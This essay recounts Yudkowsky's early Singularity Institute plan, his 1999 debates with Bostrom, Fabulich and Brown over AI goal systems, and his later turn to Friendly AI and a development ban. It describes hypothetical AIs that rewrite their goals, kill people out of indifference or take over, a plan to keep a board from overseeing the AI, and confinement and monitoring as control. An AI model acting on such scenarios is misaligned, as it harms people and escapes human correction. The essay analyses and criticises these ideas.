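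Yudkowsky set dates for the easier half of the plan but not for those last six years before 2010, because he would almost certainly have to revise them. The harder work left for those years was the self-optimizing compiler, two more versions of Aicore, and Elisson, which he considered the deepest research project humanity would ever face.

The budget was also a guess, as he readily admitted. He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could survive for at least three years. What came next would depend on how much money turned up:

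| Approximate funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal status as a charity, with no staff |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Flare and Aicore, with at least two full-time developers |
| $10 million | Development teams, professional writers and central offices |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Elisson, supporting research and large-scale publicity |

Yudkowsky thought $10 million might be enough if time were unlimited. The larger sums were mainly for speed.

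He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before superintelligence. Engineers could design space stations in advance, so that some people would survive a nanowar. Programmers could prepare a crude seed AI that would be too slow on ordinary computers but might work on the far more powerful ones that nanotechnology would make possible. He considered the seed AI the most effective precaution because it would shorten the dangerous period between nanotechnology and superintelligence.

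### The institute and its opponents

Yudkowsky planned to fund a nonprofit Singularity Institute through foundations at first and later, he hoped, through Silicon Valley millionaires. He decided against venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the software private, which would mean having ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers.

Yudkowsky worried that the institute's board might back out just before the final run, or interfere with the AI's design. He therefore wanted engineers to make the important decisions, and staff to be free to leave and start another institute with the same code. These arrangements would protect the engineers from the board, but leave nobody else able to stop them. The institute would publish its accounts, including salaries. On who should decide how to program the final AI, he wrote, "Well, me, of course",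 and then said more generally that it should be whoever knew the most about it. He thought that even a worldwide vote would do more harm than good.

Yudkowsky expected that public attention would bring strong opposition from religious believers, environmentalists, politicians and people who had lost their jobs to AI. He hoped to reach the Singularity before it became a political issue. He thought articles for newcomers could leave out the most alarming ideas as long as nothing in them contradicted the fuller documents. He was also concerned about unemployment, and wanted to favour uses of AI such as teaching over those that would raise productivity faster than the economy could adapt.

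If legislators made the work too difficult in the United States, the open-source project would move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Yudkowsky wanted backups in several countries and was willing to let programmers contribute anonymously. Patents were another obstacle, because an American patent lasted twenty years and one on an essential algorithm would still be in force when the nanowar deadline passed. Aicore's licence would let open-source projects use any invention based on Aicore, and if that failed, programmers overseas could write the disputed parts.

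### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its own history, the institute describes the Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs. The institute's official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

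On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not plan to develop its AI as open source. Instead, a private team would build a seed AI in three stages, although in January he had argued that no single project could afford to build a mind. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources, and he kept the old plan as a fallback.

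Yudkowsky gave more detail on 17 January 2001, in reply to a list member who had noticed that his dates for the Singularity kept getting earlier. He said he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, and he thought the brain needed so many of them mainly to make up for their slowness, so a fast computer could do the same work with much less computing power. He also said nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. The new plan was supposed to be both easier and more urgent.

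Flare, the first and easiest item in the original plan, survived the change of strategy for a while. The institute launched it in July 2001 as an open-source project under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky calling existing tools for AI "inadequate". The Flare Project page lists a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for the specifications and architecture. According to the documentation, Flare would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". But the team never delivered a finished language, and Timelines records that the institute cancelled the project in 2003.

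The fundraising went more as Yudkowsky had hoped. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the technology investor Peter Thiel soon agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations. Yet the AI project made little visible progress, and work on building the AI had not begun when the 2010 target date passed. In February 2011, the institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that they were still trying to "lay the basic groundwork" for building a friendly AI.

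### The forecasts and the record

Yudkowsky had presented 2010 as a goal, so missing it was not in itself a failed prediction, but he also made predictions. In 2001 he predicted that the institute's final AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He warned that this was a guess and depended heavily on funding. In a mailing-list post that January, he likewise expected 2008 but allowed for dates up to 2020. He added that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that his correspondent could "rely on it". By December 2026 there was no superintelligence of the kind he meant.

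His 1996 essay had given a later date, 2021, which he reached by extrapolating from computer hardware, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. The estimates he made after that were worse and relied more on his confidence in his own design.

The nanotechnology forecast was less accurate. By the end of 2026 nobody had built an assembler and there had been no nanowar, though Yudkowsky had once given only a 5% chance to an assembler arriving outside 2002 to 2020. He gave these dates on the assumption that no Singularity or rival technology would intervene. None did, so the assumption doesn't excuse the error. He also expected adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality by 2015, but nobody has produced any.

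The 2020 date for AI was much closer. In that year the best language models could write fluent text but were still poor programmers, a weakness they had overcome by late 2026. But Yudkowsky may not deserve much credit for the date. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that both experts and non-experts most often place AI 15 to 25 years away, and in 2000 he placed it 20 years away.

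Yudkowsky was more perceptive about what AI would be used for. Helping programmers became one of its major commercial uses. The plan describes a stage at which people do most ordinary programming by telling an AI what they want in natural language, which is a fair description of much programming in 2026. But he considered this stage optional and thought it might be nearly as dangerous as nanotechnology. It also came about without Flare or the institute's help.

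In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel counts the nanotechnology forecast and the institute's AI forecast as fairly clear failures. He acknowledges that he chose unfavourable examples and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the first, but thinks they show a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also complains that Yudkowsky never seems to have publicly taken these failures into account. That complaint is a little too strong, since in a dialogue published in 2021 Yudkowsky quotes his 1999 estimate of 2020 for a seed AI and "before 2015" for nanowar, and treats it as plainly wrong.

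The plan depended more on whether AI or molecular assemblers came first than on when either arrived. AI became very capable while assemblers remained hypothetical, so the race Yudkowsky had planned around never took place.

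## Why a hostile AI was not the main worry, and what changed

Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology made sense only if a superintelligence was likely to be less dangerous than a nanowar, and he thought it was. He believed a machine would have no reason to be selfish, because selfishness comes from evolution and nobody sensible would breed AIs to compete with one another. He also argued that an AI with no built-in goals would try to work out what was worth doing, and that people should want it to.

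### The interim goal argument

The argument dates from the 1998 design, but the clearest surviving version is in a post of 24 February 1999. There Yudkowsky imagines switching on an AI that has no goals. He argues that either at least one goal has value or none does. If none does, the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another, so that possibility doesn't affect its choice. The AI can therefore act as if something has value, without having to believe it.

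Suppose that p is the probability that something has value, and V(A) is how good action A would be in that case. Then

expected value of A = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A).

Since p multiplies every option equally, it doesn't affect which option is best. A 1% chance that something matters leads to the same choice as a 99% chance.

The AI still has to find out which actions have a high V, and at first it does not know what the valuable goal is. But some rules of thumb apply to any goal. Thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so the AI has a reason to think about the unknown goal too. It also has a reason to become more intelligent, since a more intelligent mind is more likely to discover what matters and bring it about. Thinking about the unknown goal and becoming more intelligent are the interim goals. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to himself, and for a human it implies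 that one should build a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky described this as a formal result, and Bostrom replied, "What?!?" The step that removes p is sound, but it has no bearing on V. Yudkowsky also needed to show that a superintelligence would act on what it discovered and that people would have reason to welcome the outcome, and neither follows from the arithmetic.

### Value to whom?

Dan Fabulich, a list member at Yale, found a gap in the first step. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999), a post of 24 March, he pointed out that goals might have real value, but only to whoever holds them. A person and an AI could then both be right and still be in conflict. If the AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, for example, that would be good for the AI and bad for him, so he would be right to oppose building it. This possibility does not cancel out, as the possibility that nothing matters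 does.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. They give the value of building the AI to a person who might end up as spare parts:

| Possibility | Chance | Value of building the AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some things have objective value | 1% | +10 | +0.1 |
| Value is real but relative to the agent | 30% | −5 | −1.5 |
| Nothing has value | 69% | 0 | 0 |

Including the middle row lowers the total from +0.1 to −1.4, which changes the right choice from building the AI to not building it.

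Yudkowsky replied within hours that the published section on interim goals was out of date and that he had separated the idea from objective morality. The AI had to assume only that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich was welcome to add "to the AI". This reply shows that the AI could still make choices, but it removes the reason for building the AI, since Fabulich can fairly ask why he should want it to do whatever is most correct to itself.

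### The dispute with Bostrom

A month earlier, Yudkowsky had argued with Nick Bostrom about whether programmers should give an AI fixed goals from the start. The argument grew out of a transhumanist FAQ that suggested programming posthuman minds with a moral code. Billy Brown called this mind control and expected it to fail. Bostrom replied that responsible parents instil values in their children. He argued that programmers couldn't violate the AI's rights before it existed, because they were still choosing which possible person to create. He compared leaving values out of such a powerful being to giving nuclear weapons to a very clever, egomaniac toddler.

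Bostrom wanted the AI to respect human rights as one of its fundamental values. "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there," he wrote. He thought the value would last because a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it. People, for example, know that their survival instinct is left over from evolution, and they don't try to get rid of it. If there was an objective morality, the AI could still discover it. He was even willing to let the AI rewrite its goals once it was intelligent enough to know what it was doing.

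Yudkowsky said he could accept this, but would much prefer an AI with no initial goals. He worried that an AI might go insane if the goals its programmers gave it conflicted with the ones it worked out for itself.

Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he imagined two AIs built to the design of Elisson, his planned seed AI. Bostrom's version has a fixed goal of maximising joy. Yudkowsky's has interim goals, set up so that they also favour joy over pain. At first the two make the same choices. Then each AI notices that its goal system is badly designed and replaces it. Yudkowsky's AI can translate its goals into the new system because it knows the reasoning behind them. Bostrom's may decide that its goal was a quirk of the old system and leave it out. Yudkowsky gave four reasons why his own AI would do better:

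- Distribution: its goals run all through its knowledge and methods of reasoning, so it can rebuild one that it loses.
- Reduction: it can break a goal down into simple links in a chain of justification, which are easier to carry over than an unexplained whole.
- Simplicity: a fixed goal is an exception to the way the rest of the system works, and exceptions translate badly.
- Declarativity: its goals are thoughts, and thoughts survive a change of architecture better than the code that does the thinking.

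Yudkowsky wrote in *Summary* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that an integrated goal regenerates when damaged, whereas if you "whack an arbitrary goal", "it falls apart". These are sensible points about how software loses information when someone rewrites it. But a bad integrated goal would regenerate as readily as a good one, so programmers would find it harder to correct a mistake.

Bostrom's best reply was one he had already made to Brown, who expected the AI to improve its own goal system. "Improve according to what standard?" Bostrom asked. An AI that wants joy will judge a redesign by how much joy it leads to, so it has every reason to keep that goal in the new design. Yudkowsky's example works only if the AI is careless about this. Yudkowsky more or less conceded the point, adding that if either of them had done his job properly, the AI would have screamed for advice before changing its goals.

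Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would have goals. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not have a goal system, because goals were only one way of connecting choices to the rest of a mind. Bostrom thought goals were part of what intelligence means, since even a military commander with no emotions has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

Yudkowsky cited his own history as evidence that fundamental values change. His had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" through "serve humanity" and "bring about a Singularity" to "do what is right". Bostrom replied that "do what is right" was almost empty, and that a value someone gives up after reflection was probably never fundamental. Two days later, he added that someone who stops believing in healing crystals has corrected a factual mistake.

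Yudkowsky said he did not intend to let "selfish, badly programmed" AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity, since people might have intrinsic moral value. Bostrom did not want to be wiped out by AIs of more than human intelligence either, and asked whether Yudkowsky would say the same about them. Under his own reasoning, Yudkowsky had no clear way to say yes, because if a superintelligence was the best judge of what mattered and it judged that people did not matter, he had no higher authority to appeal to.

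Bostrom's arguments were stronger on most points, but he was optimistic too. He thought confinement and close monitoring would be enough for AIs of about human level. For a superintelligence, he suggested stating its values in ordinary language and making it want to interpret them as its makers intended. He did not explain how to make it want this, which later became the central problem.

### A tool instead of a mind

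Late in 1998, Brown had proposed avoiding the problem by building a tool without consciousness. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying system of such complexity, but he took this as a reason not to build one. He thought a sentient, self-improving AI would be "extremely" dangerous. His tool would use much of the same design, but it would have one top-level goal and stop running when it had achieved it. It would have no module for thinking about its own thoughts, and although it could write other programs, it could not rewrite itself while running. Brown expected the tool to improve more slowly than a seed AI but to be ready much sooner, so it might help people enhance their own intelligence before an AI could take over the world.

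Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could remove these features and still have something useful. To solve a hard problem, the tool would have to break it into smaller ones, and so would start forming its own goals. It would also have to notice which of its methods worked. Eurisko, the existing program closest to what Brown wanted, would have collapsed without that ability. Somebody would build a seed AI eventually, so he thought the safety question was who would build it and when. He also said he would trust an AI over any human, including himself.

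Brown's idea has held up fairly well, since language models became extremely useful without being able to redesign themselves as they ran. But Yudkowsky was right that such limits would be hard to maintain, since companies were soon using the same models as agents on long tasks and to help build their successors.

### Asimov Laws and precautions

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots must obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming humans. In July 1999, Yudkowsky told a list member that such laws were "a really, really bad idea" and referred him to the section on interim goals. In the plan, he feared that a nervous board would demand "unworkable Asimov Laws" just before the final run.

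Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that a rush to the Singularity required maturity, which he said meant recognising real risks, such as nanowar, and taking necessary ones, among which he counted "not meddling with the seed AI". He could not be sure what philosophy the person in charge of the design would hold, but thought that someone who understood the AI intimately was "unlikely to voluntarily do anything blatantly suicidal, and that's enough for me". This reasoning does not cover a designer who makes a fatal mistake.

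He also doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as a human baby or a "baby AI". Even if it did, he thought avoiding nanowar mattered more.

The plan did include some precautions. Yudkowsky wanted the second version of Aicore to have a simple, hand-written interim goal system in case the AIs sharing improvements took off by themselves. The third version would need "almost all the precautions we'd want in a real AI". The surviving text does not list them, but his February 1999 posts give examples, such as "You are fallible", "Don't harm humans" and "Don't delete these precautions". The AI would hold these as beliefs with reasons attached, and the programmers would protect them by explaining them more fully.

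He also wanted the AI to weigh what could go wrong when it changed itself. He recognized that a failed change to its code might shut it down, but a failed change to its goals might cause "unbounded catastrophe". But he expected the AI to need this caution only until it reached superintelligence, after which "fallibility is no longer an issue". That may be true of mistakes in reasoning, but an AI that reasons perfectly could still pursue a goal that people would hate.

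### When speed stops helping

Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, and that without a Singularity humanity destroys itself, as Yudkowsky expected. Let P be the probability of reaching the Singularity, and u the probability that the AI then turns out badly and kills everyone. The value of a plan is

P × (1 − u).

If u stays the same whatever the programmers do, a higher P is always better, even when u is large. Even if the AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone, hurrying would still make sense, because the only alternative is a nanowar that is certain to kill everyone. This is roughly the plan's position.

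The result can change if haste makes the AI more dangerous. In this illustration, which uses made-up numbers, a fast project is more likely to beat nanotechnology but leaves less time for working on the AI's goals:

| | P | u | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast project | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Careful project | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The careful project is better, although it is more likely to lose the race. The fast project would be better only if its u were below one third.

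Yudkowsky had little reason to weigh finishing sooner against making the AI safer while he believed in interim goals. If a superintelligence works out for itself what is right, extra years spent on its goals gain very little. Once the programmers' work on the goals affects the outcome, the case for finishing by 2005 or 2010 needs an estimate of how much safety each year of delay would add, and the plan doesn't contain one.

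### Default goals and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky described the change in a post of 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding of the Singularity Institute. Samantha Atkins, a list member, had questioned his scenario of a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would manage the solar system much as an operating system manages a computer. He said he now believed, as he had not two years earlier, that programmers could give the AI default goals in case there turned out to be no "meaning of life". He had moved to what he called a split case, with one branch for objective morality and another for subjective morality. Fabulich had told him eighteen months earlier that the second branch was missing.

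He remained very confident. He said he could write a complete set of instructions for the Sysop immediately if he had to, though only with some dangerous shortcuts. Much of this confidence came from his plan to give the AI the same goal structure he had. When he had believed in interim goals alone, he had wanted to build an AI that had only those. But he now thought that a simple, hand-written goal system "could easily be dangerous", and he had been planning to put one in the second version of Aicore. He decided he needed to write a web page about Friendly AI.

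The page grew to nearly the length of a book. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the institute published that June, he defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans. His shorthand for what such an AI should bring about included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He now wrote that failure could cause arbitrarily large harm and that the future of humanity was at stake. A design could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because the AI would outgrow both.

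Yudkowsky still thought that a really good design would recover from its makers' errors, and that a perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was. He discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computer hardware and kills everyone in the process. He answered that everybody in the audience can see that this is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might see it too. This reasoning is close to the mistake that Bostrom had warned about in 1999, because an AI could understand exactly why people object and carry on anyway.

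Yudkowsky's views on AI policy had changed less. The table of contents marks regulating AI and relinquishing it with minus signs, and "selective support" for the right projects with a plus sign.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about fixed goals. In 1999 he had called an absolutely constant goal system a "chimera". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he treated keeping a goal constant while an AI rewrites itself as necessary and, in theory, relatively straightforward. He thought it was harder to choose a goal that would not wipe out the human species.

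### What Yudkowsky later recalled

In September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about these years in a series of blog posts. In "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", he says his younger self treated morality as a mystery and expected a superintelligence to solve it. In "That Tiny Note of Discord", he says he had confused what is right with whatever would persuade any sufficiently intelligent mind. He traces his change of mind to a small worry about what the AI should do if life had no meaning. He began working on a backup plan for that unlikely case, which made him think technically about an AI's goals for the first time.

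The September 2000 post supports this account of how the change began, but the 1999 posts are more hedged than the beliefs he later said he had held. By March 1999 he was saying that the AI's design did not depend on objective morality, and he never promised that a superintelligence would keep people alive. He argued that building one was the right bet if anything mattered at all, rather than simply trusting that it would be good.

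"The Magnitude of His Own Folly" describes Yudkowsky's later, more painful realization that his original project could have killed everyone if it had worked, despite his good intentions. He concluded that he should have refused to go ahead until he knew it was safe. He wrote this some years later, and nothing in the posts from 1999 and 2000 shows him thinking it at the time. In September 2000 he still believed in his plan and was adding a safeguard to it.

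### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The view Yudkowsky settled on has two parts. The first, in his words as quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), is that "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the idea that recognising what is right in itself motivates a person to do it. The interim goal argument had relied on a very similar idea. The second part is that an AI does not have to hate people to kill them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues attribute the danger to indifference, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, including those people are using.

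In September 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In their view, nobody can choose what a modern AI ends up wanting, because companies train AIs instead of designing them. They compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to have as many descendants as possible, but humans invented contraception. People now understand what evolution selected them for, but that knowledge has not made them want to have as many children as they can.

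In terms of the calculation above, they put u very close to 1 for any project that anyone could start today, fast or careful. They also reject the assumption that the alternative is extinction by some other technology, so they see nothing to gain by hurrying. They want an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI and to monitor large collections of advanced chips. In 2000 Yudkowsky was prepared to move his project abroad to escape regulation. He now wants governments to enforce the ban everywhere, and to be willing to bomb a data centre if a country refuses to stop.
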